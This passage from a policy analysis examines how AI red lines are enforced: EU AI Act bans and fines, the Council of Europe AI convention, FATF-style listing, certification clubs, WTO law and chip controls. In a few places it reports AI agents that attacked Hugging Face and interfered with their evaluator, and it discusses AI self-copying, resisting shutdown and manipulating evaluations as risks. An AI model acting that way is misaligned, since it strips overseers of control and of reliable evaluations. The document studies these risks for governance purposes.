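- using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation
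- identifying people in public in real time for policing, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat
- generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent (since December 2026)
- generating child sexual abuse material (since December 2026).

Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) gives examples of banned practices from the Commission's guidance, such as using AI to rank people's likelihood of defaulting on a loan by their skin colour or their behaviour on social networks. The guidance is not binding, and the Court of Justice has the last word on what the bans mean. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

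### How the EU added two bans in nine months

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act contained no new bans. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, added new bans to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content. The two institutions adopted the final text in June, and the bans applied from December.

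In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay the whole package, while Ireland wanted them included. The Council can pass such a law with the votes of 15 of the 27 states if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one government could not block it the way Russia blocked the talks in Geneva.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, since the Act already provides for regular reviews of Article 5. EDRi accepts that the harm is real. Its complaint about procedure is reasonable, because a government can use the same rushed process to remove a ban. But victims would probably have waited longer for the regular review.

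The final text is quite narrow. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make the forbidden material. A provider of a general image generator breaks it only if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and produces such material foreseeably and repeatedly without significant technical changes. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons or adjusting the brightness of an existing picture.

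Lawmakers relied on these limits to argue that the bans are proportionate restrictions on free expression and business. The argument seems sound, because a company can keep selling an ordinary image generator if it installs good filters.

### Following one complaint

The amended Act gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions such as policing, and for AI built into very large platforms. If an image generator on a large social network turned a Dublin woman's photograph into a realistic nude, and the network's owner had built both the generator and the model behind it, the AI Office would be responsible.

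She can use the Office's online complaint tool. She could also sue the company in a national court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If a national regulator refers the case instead, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

The Office can request information before it opens a formal investigation. Once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open one and notify the company. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order the company to explain its system or provide access to it. If national law requires a warrant, a national judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge cannot decide whether the investigation was necessary, because only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

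The company may then offer commitments, such as blocking edits that remove clothes from photographs of real people. If the Office considers them good enough, it can make them legally binding and close the case. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case and the company could be fined, whereas breaking the Seoul pledges carries no fine.

Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings and lets it see most of the file. It can then find a breach, order the company to correct it or withdraw the system, and impose a fine. It must publish the decision. The company can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the company ignores an order, the Office can add daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a firm with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be about €6.8 million a day.

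If a small company had built the same tool on somebody else's model, a national authority would handle the case. It could give the company up to 15 working days to withdraw the tool. If the company refused, the authority could temporarily ban the tool in its own country and notify the other member states and the Commission. The deadlines after notification are shorter for suspected breaches of Article 5 than for other violations. If nobody objects within 30 days, the other countries have to restrict the tool too. If somebody objects, the Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide whether the ban was justified.

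The Act may not apply to the man who made the picture, because its rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. The authorities would then have to prosecute him under criminal law. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz thinks requiring an identifiable victim sets the bar too high, and that the researcher Silvia Semenzin wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent. Under the recitals, tools intended for such images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which partly meets Semenzin's demand.

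### Investigating a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, large models that can perform many different tasks. Only the Commission enforces these rules. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. Training such a model is legal, but the provider must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

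Suppose independent scientists warn the Commission that a newly released model is much better at planning cyberattacks than its provider admitted. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the provider's test results and other documents. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require the provider to grant access to the model's programming interface or source code.

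If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before taking any of these steps, it may talk to the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Article 101 allows fines if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, refused access, or supplied misleading information. The provider can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

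Unlike the voluntary pledges, this procedure gives an outside authority, the Commission, the power to examine a model and take it off the market. But the Act does not set a level of danger at which the Commission must do so. The Commission also has to learn of the problem first, and it depends heavily on what the provider reports.

### What a breach can cost

For large firms, each fine is capped at a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion (7 per cent) for a prohibited practice and up to €1.5 billion (3 per cent) for breaking a duty on general-purpose models.

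Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower of the two amounts for breaches involving AI systems. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to small mid-caps, the next size up, except for prohibited practices.

| Breach | General ceiling | Firm with €50 billion turnover | Small mid-cap with €100 million | Small firm with €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €3.5 billion | €35 million | €0.7 million |
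| Most other duties for AI systems | 3% or €15 million | €1.5 billion | €3 million | €0.3 million |
| Misleading information to regulators | 1% or €7.5 million | €0.5 billion | €1 million | €0.1 million |
| Duty on general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €1.5 billion | €15 million | €15 million |

Proportionality also affects how far below the ceiling a fine is set. Under Article 99, regulators consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional. They also consider the firm's size, any profit from the breach, its cooperation, and whether it reported the breach itself. They must take account of fines other authorities already imposed for the same conduct. A careful company that quickly reports an accident should therefore pay much less than one that conceals a deliberate breach.

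Regulators usually fine a firm after it has profited from the breach. If they caught one breach in five, the expected cost of the maximum €3.5 billion fine would be €700 million, so it would deter only breaches worth less than that. An expected loss of that size is a serious threat to most business plans, though perhaps not to those of a company that expects to dominate the industry.

The relief for small firms is more worrying. A small nudification service with €10 million in revenue might make €3 million in profit before anyone stopped it. Its maximum fine would be €700,000, less than a quarter of that profit, so it would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught. Regulators can still shut the service down, and prosecutors may bring criminal charges. But the lower ceiling weakens the bans for small companies of this kind, which are quite likely to break them.

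### What regulators have done so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act by early December 2026. The first bans had by then been in force for 22 months, and fines for breaching them had been possible since August 2025. The Commission had been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models for only four months.

On 2 December, the day the new bans took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, not the AI Act. It also published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027, The Brussels Times reports.

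The older law is a sensible tool for this problem because even a nudification service run from a country that ignores EU orders needs app stores and search engines to find customers. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) lists platforms hosted outside the EU as a challenge for regulators. The case of Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of faces from the internet, shows how hard enforcement can be. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, but the company disputes that European law applies to it.

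Companies may have quietly dropped forbidden products, so a lack of fines does not prove that the bans have failed. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the new bans will at least make large companies think harder about safeguards, according to Entrevue. The Commission's cases also tend to be slow. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

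Member states were supposed to designate their national regulators by August 2025, but almost a year later the amending regulation still cited delays in setting them up as a reason to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Many regulators may also lack the legal powers to enforce the new bans, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which cites Tech Policy Press. A company could exploit this by basing itself in a country with a weak regulator.

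Lawmakers responded by giving the AI Office more of the work. This should help with the largest companies, whose products are the same everywhere. However, the regulation specifies only "adequate" resources for the Office, not how many inspectors it will get. National authorities also remain responsible for most small providers and for police use of AI. Each country decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies, so a government that breaks a ban may face no fine at home. The Commission could take that country to the Court of Justice, but such cases often take years.

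### A treaty with two ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and would legally bind the countries that ratify it.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no others.

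The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month wait, Eunews reports. The EU is not a member, so at least two of the three remaining ratifications must come from member countries. If all three arrived during December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Even then, the convention would not ban anything by itself. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered social scoring and decided to allow it could claim to have complied with Article 16, though it might still violate other parts of the convention.

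Public authorities, and companies working for them, must follow the convention's principles, such as privacy, equality and transparency. For other companies, a government can either apply the same principles or take other suitable measures. Norway chose the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations for private companies through the AI Act, so the convention adds little to what those companies must do in the EU.

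Each party must report on how it has carried out the convention within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the parties' representatives, which decides their format. Nobody inspects a party's AI systems to check whether its report is true.

If a party used AI to single out peaceful protesters for punishment, the others could raise the matter at the Conference and try to negotiate. They could also take unfriendly but lawful measures. Countermeasures would be legally doubtful because the victims would be the violator's own citizens. The convention provides for no fines, has no court of its own, and lets a party leave with about three months' notice.

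Victims might do better in court. The AI convention requires countries to provide remedies for human rights violations, and people in all 46 Council of Europe states can eventually go to the European Court of Human Rights. The court could not fine anyone under the AI convention, but it can order a government to pay compensation for violating the older European Convention on Human Rights, which it enforces. People in the United States, Canada or Japan cannot use the court.

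A weak treaty can be a reasonable first step because countries can strengthen it later. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 without limits on any chemical, and agreed on specific cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries could add a similar protocol to the AI convention, and its flexible wording probably made it easier for the United States and other non-European countries to sign. But the ozone negotiators were dealing with measurable chemicals that soon had affordable substitutes, while the AI convention's parties have not yet agreed on any use of AI that all of them should ban.

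### Security services and unreleased models

Both laws have exemptions for defence and national security. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor supplies them. The convention excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The AI Act could therefore prohibit police from using a facial recognition system in a public square without prohibiting an intelligence agency from using the same system there for national security.

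The EU had limited room to go further, because its treaties leave national security to each member state. But governments cannot escape EU law simply by citing national security, as the Court of Justice held in a 2020 case on communications data. Intelligence agencies also remain subject to national courts and human rights law, though an outsider would rarely learn enough about a secret system to bring a case.

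Article 5 also does little about loss of human control. It does not forbid AI systems to copy themselves, break into computers or resist being shut down. The rules on systemic risk cover some of this danger by requiring providers to assess it and allowing the Commission to restrict a model. But these rules mainly concern models that companies put on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Internal use can also be dangerous, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test.

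Lawmakers could model a behavioural red line on the new ban on intimate imagery. They could forbid the release of any system that foreseeably and repeatedly copies itself without permission and lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators could test for this without proving that the company intended it. But to cover the most dangerous cases, the ban would have to apply before release, and inspectors would need access to the company's laboratory.

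EDRi also points out that EU companies can still export systems that Article 5 bans at home. A firm in Europe could, for example, build a social scoring system for a foreign government. The EU could close this gap without anyone else's agreement. Since 2006, it has banned exports of equipment that has no practical use except executions or torture.

Companies can respond to European law by withholding products. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU in 2024, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Critics of regulation see such decisions as evidence that Europe is losing useful technology. But Meta complained about unpredictable regulation in general, and Apple blamed a competition law, so neither case is strong evidence about whether Article 5 keeps products out of Europe.

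If a company withholds a product from the EU because Article 5 forbids it, the ban has worked as intended there. It protects people in Europe from emotion detectors at work, whatever employers do elsewhere. But withholding a self-copying model from the EU market would not protect them, because the model could reach European computers from anywhere.

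## Peer review, blacklists and market access

The EU can keep products out of its large market, but it cannot make other governments adopt its bans. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has come closer to getting governments to adopt its rules on financial crime. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now works against terrorist financing too. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty and are not legally binding, but the more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network have all promised to apply them (FATF, 2026).

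### From an evaluation to a listing

FATF's main tool is the *mutual evaluation*, in which officials from several countries examine another country's defences. They read its laws, then spend about two weeks questioning its regulators, prosecutors and banks. Their report grades the country's written rules against each of the 40 Recommendations and its results in 11 areas, such as whether courts confiscate criminals' money. FATF's members debate, adopt and publish the report.

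A country with very poor grades usually has a year to fix the worst problems. If it fails, FATF can put it on the *grey list*, and its government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The *black list* is for countries with more serious failings. FATF asks governments to make their banks check business with blacklisted countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to restrict financial dealings with them ("countermeasures"). After FATF's October 2026 meeting, the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, but warned that it might do the same for Myanmar if the country made no further progress by February 2027.

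FATF cannot fine anyone, so the pressure comes from governments and banks. In the United States, grey-listing does not by itself require banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with the listed country, according to National Law Review. EU law goes further, because the European Commission largely copies FATF's lists into its own list of high-risk non-EU countries, and European banks must examine transactions involving those countries more closely.

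Banks also have their own reasons to be cautious. HSBC paid the American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over weak controls on money laundering. A bank that earns $50,000 a year from handling payments for a small foreign bank will probably close the account if the extra checks cost $60,000, even though no law requires it to.

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to improve its supervision of banks, its records of who owns companies, and its investigations. By June 2026 it had substantially completed these reforms. Inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and the country left the list on 30 October 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) notes that leaving the list does not guarantee cheaper loans or more investment.

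### What listing does to capital and to laws

Two studies have tried to measure the cost of a grey-listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, combines data on bank transactions, capital flows and foreign exchange. It finds that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly output of $80 billion, that is $260 million to $520 million a quarter. A separate test compares flows just before and after FATF publishes its decision, and shows a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Some firms pull back while the evaluation is still under way, so these figures may understate the full effect.

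Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, also found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. Their average estimate of 7.6 per cent of GDP is much higher than the other study's, so the true cost is quite uncertain, and a fall in inflows is not the same as a loss of income. But both studies suggest that a public list with no legal force can do noticeable damage.

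Governments seem to respond to being blacklisted. By February 2025, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had publicly named 114 jurisdictions and removed 86 of them after reforms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF's finding that 76 per cent of countries complied with its Recommendations in 2022, compared with 36 per cent in 2012. These figures don't show what would have happened without the lists. The political scientist Julia Morse provided better evidence in 2019 by comparing countries over time. She found that listing made countries more likely to pass adequate laws against terrorist financing, and that the effect was stronger in those that depended more on international markets.

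It is easier to count the laws countries have passed than to tell whether they have reduced money laundering, because, as Trager and colleagues concede, nobody can readily measure how much of it takes place. North Korea and Iran have spent many years on the black list. They had little left to lose, because international sanctions had already cut them off from most of the financial system.

### Why poor countries complain

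The most common criticism is that listing hurts poor states most. They have few trained investigators and often get bad grades for reasons other than unwillingness. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the results assessed in the world's least developed countries had received the lowest grade for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Banks also have less reason to keep working with these countries, because the fixed cost of extra checks is large compared with the business they bring. When banks leave, migrants pay more to send money home and charities struggle to pay their staff.

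Rich countries can fail an evaluation without the same consequences. The United States received the lowest grade for transparency about company ownership in its 2016 evaluation, but FATF never listed it. Members have adopted a new evaluation of the United States and plan to publish it this month.

FATF has accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and it now normally doesn't target the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF has also agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity. An AI regime could avoid much of the problem from the start, since most poor countries have no developer capable of crossing a development red line.

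### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, chaired FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She argued in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Like banks, these companies compete across borders and share risks that none of them can contain. She wants expert panels from the public and private sectors to judge companies and states by real-world outcomes. Those that comply would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman helped to build the system she is assessing and also runs an AI company, so her assessment may be somewhat generous.

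In September, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of a system that copies itself, builds its successors, evades oversight or enables a biological or cyber catastrophe. She proposed that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, rather than on a permanent limit to the speed of development. They would also agree on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

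Her suggested signs are:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what a system is doing.

With most red lines, a government may learn of a breach only when it is too late to act. A warning before the line is crossed is a good answer to this problem, but it has to come early. Suppose an AI capability is measured by a test, its score doubles every four months, and it becomes dangerous at 100. A warning at 50 would leave only four months to act.

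| Warning, as a share of the dangerous level | Time left if capability doubles every 4 months | Time left if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 27 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 75% | Under 2 months | About 3 months |

FATF's schedule would be far too slow for AI. Its new round of evaluations takes six years, and Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to complete its action plan. An AI version would need continuous measurement, and the slowdown would have to start automatically, before anyone argued about whether it was justified.

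False alarms do more harm when slowdowns are automatic. A company's compute may jump simply because it has gained customers. If each of Wagman's five signs independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm in a year, and any one of them could start a pause, the chance of at least one needless pause would be 41 per cent. Requiring two signs in the same year would reduce it to about 8 per cent, but would also delay some genuine warnings.

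The attack on Hugging Face in July would be an interesting test case for a pact. Wagman points out that the agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which fits her second sign. Under a pact, OpenAI would no longer decide the response, so the parties would need to have agreed beforehand who decides that a sign has appeared, what must stop, and who can allow it to restart. She recognises that embedded evaluators would help inside a company but would not show the Chinese government whether an American laboratory was continuing in secret. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the sensible choice.

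### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues offer a more detailed plan for penalizing countries that don't comply, with an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though their report does not represent the views of their employers.

To earn a certificate, a country would first need suitable laws. In the report's sketch, these would require licences for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would also bar data centres from renting computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. The organisation would then audit whether the country had passed these laws and could reliably enforce them. The compute threshold already looks low, but the report predicted that it would change over time.

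Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export models, chips and other inputs to those countries. The scientists at IDAIS also proposed making market access depend on an international audit, but said much less about how this would work.

National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a rival country's inspectors would not see the most valuable trade secrets, and a regulator that found a breach could act without waiting for an international vote. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their firms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also favours this kind of help, because countries that cannot meet the standards may lose access to powerful AI.

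The plan also deals with governments that leave it to others to punish a violator. A country could keep its certificate only if its own laws banned trade with uncertified countries, so a government that refused to impose the ban would lose its own market access. The authors admit that the same pressure could also draw countries out of the scheme. If a large market left, others might follow, and the scheme would shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

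Certifying whole countries is also unfair to some companies. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its customers, while a reckless one in a certified country could keep selling until its regulator noticed.

### What planes and ships can teach

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. Only national authorities, not ICAO, can ground planes. One of them, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also assesses foreign governments against ICAO's standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. The penalty was fairly mild and hardly affected passengers who already had tickets. Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023.

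ICAO helps countries improve as well as auditing them. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses. Trager and colleagues report that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and engines must account for much of this, so we can conclude only that the system is compatible with a very good safety record.

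Shipping rules rely on ports for enforcement. The International Maritime Organization audits the countries where owners register their ships, but it cannot punish those countries. If a country neglects its duties, ports elsewhere may inspect its ships more often, detain them or turn them away. A shipowner who loses a week in port has a good reason to register in a country with a better record. This works because a ship has to dock eventually, and an inspector can then look at the hull.

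Aviation also shows what happens when the leading producer's regulator makes a mistake. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other authorities largely relied on its judgement. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the EU a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March. An AI certificate for the United States would likewise depend on American regulators being strict with American companies, so other countries would need the right to refuse a product from a certified country in an emergency.

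### How the ozone treaty made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade limits to persuade countries to join. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. Members also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the rules anyway. Every country eventually joined.

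Limits on market access work only once enough countries have joined. Suppose a country's exports of AI products are worth 100 units a year to it, and meeting the standard costs 30. If it stays out, it loses its exports to members, so joining pays once members buy more than 30 per cent of its exports. If non-members retaliate by closing their markets to members, a country that joins loses its exports to non-members. With s as the members' share of its exports, the country then gets 100s − 30 if it joins and 100(1 − s) if it stays out, so joining pays only when s is above 65 per cent.

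Founders can lower that hurdle by paying some of the costs. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer members paid for new equipment. If the founders of an AI club covered 20 of the 30 units of cost, the hurdle would fall from 30 to 10 per cent without retaliation, and from 65 to 55 per cent with it.

The protocol is also lenient towards members that admit they are in trouble. A country can report its own failure to a committee of ten members and work out a plan with it. Members can respond first with technical and financial help, then with formal cautions, and finally by suspending the country's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals but also supported international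 funding to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. An AI agreement could treat a regulator that had lost control of a laboratory similarly, but it could not wait five years for results.

A forbidden AI training run would be harder to detect than emissions of banned ozone-depleting chemicals, because it leaves no trace in the air that a foreign laboratory could sample. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

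### Why AI is harder to keep out

Customs officers can't inspect AI services the way they inspect goods, because answers from a model in an uncertified country arrive as encrypted traffic that looks like any other. Members would have to enforce a ban on uncertified AI through intermediaries such as app stores, payment companies and cloud providers. Large firms would probably obey the ban because they fear fines and lawsuits, but individuals could easily get round it.

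Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to banks. They know who rents thousands of chips, and governments can require them to verify their customers' identities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such checks as a strong fit for national regulation and describes FATF-style peer review as a way to align them across countries without a treaty. These checks may be the easiest part of the FATF model to copy, since they don't require new border controls or agreement on a list of dangerous models.

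FATF's experience with cryptocurrency is less encouraging. Wagman says more than 120 countries have adopted the standards she helped to write, but in October FATF decided it had to speed up their implementation considerably. Thomson illustrates the difficulty with Thailand, where stolen money can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take 20 hours on average to realise what has happened.

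A rule on everything made *with* uncertified AI would be almost impossible to apply, because a car might contain one bracket that an engineer designed with such a model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. An AI club would do better to cover only models, the services that run on them, and products that contain a model.

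Revoking a country's certificate would not remove copies of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Members could forbid companies to use those copies, but a ban would not deter terrorists seeking help with a pathogen. The certificate would therefore have to require testing before the weights were released. The threat of losing all AI exports might persuade a government to require these tests, as long as its companies had much to export.

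For the same reason, restricting market access can work even against a dangerous model that nobody sells. If a laboratory keeps a forbidden system for its own research, other countries have no product to refuse, but other AI companies in the laboratory's country would suffer if the country lost its certificate, so they would have good reason to press their government to act. Military projects would not be covered, because Trager and colleagues' proposal applies only to civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence or national security recur across its sample and that rules for those fields are often unpublished, so a certifier could not easily see what it was leaving out.

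The greatest weakness of this approach is that it would be hard to enforce against the United States and China, the countries most able to cross a development red line. FATF has rarely disciplined its most powerful members. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on either list. Refusing American AI would hurt most members far more than refusing loans to a small economy, so they would be tempted to find reasons to renew the United States' certificate. Reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, as the plan suggests, would make them more likely to join but would also give them a say in their own cases.

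If only one of the United States and China joined, the other could start its own club. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, warn that dissatisfied countries can look for a friendlier forum or create rival bodies. Countries that sell to both sides would then need two certificates, perhaps with incompatible rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with a few major countries, which is sensible if they include both the United States and China. Without those two, a club could still discipline medium-sized producers and keep some unsafe products out of members' hospitals and banks, but it could do very little about the most dangerous training runs.

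### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat one member's goods worse than another's. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would break that promise, so governments would need an exception. The main trade agreements allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available.

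Trager and colleagues think their scheme would probably pass this test if it worked, particularly because the WTO's agreement on technical standards encourages countries to base their rules on international ones. That seems right for a well-designed ban, but a dispute over shrimp shows how a badly designed one could fail. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own and rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and let in individual shipments that met the standard, and the Appellate Body approved the revised ban in 2001.

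An AI club could accept different national laws that achieve similar safety, and could give a careful company in an uncertified country a way to prove that its product is safe. Certifying countries is meant to put pressure on their governments. Letting companies qualify on their own would weaken that pressure, but it would also spare companies that had done nothing wrong.

Online services come under a separate agreement, which guarantees market access only in the sectors that each country has opened. In 2005, judges held that the American ban on internet gambling pursued a legitimate aim, but ruled against the United States because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to domestic firms taking bets on horse races. A country that barred foreign AI for crossing a red line would have to hold its own developers to the same line.

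Governments may prefer to rely on the security exception, which permits any action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, including trade in arms and "war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel decided that judges could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The discovery of a secret project to build a forbidden system might count as an emergency, but a general precaution against unsafe AI probably would not.

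Losing a WTO case may not matter much in practice. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, leaving it unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the ruling without effect by appealing, as the United States did over steel. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves. Even a final ruling does not compensate exporters for past losses. The losing country is supposed to change its rules, and if it refuses, the winner may impose trade restrictions of its own.

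## Cutting off AI chips

Besides refusing to buy a violator's products, other countries can refuse to sell it chips. Only a handful of governments would have to take part, because very few companies design advanced AI chips, make them or build the machines used to make them.

### Who controls the supply

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates.

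These companies hire others to make their chips, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists Samsung of South Korea second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures include simple chips for televisions and cars, so TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it.

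The chipmakers in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American companies make other essential tools.

A coalition doesn't need to control every stage. Where a stage has only one supplier, that supplier's government can act alone. Cutting off chips affects a buyer within weeks, whereas a chipmaker that can't get new machines keeps running its old ones for years. But chips are easier to smuggle, because they fit in a suitcase, while an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular visits from ASML's engineers.

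### How far the allies have aligned their controls

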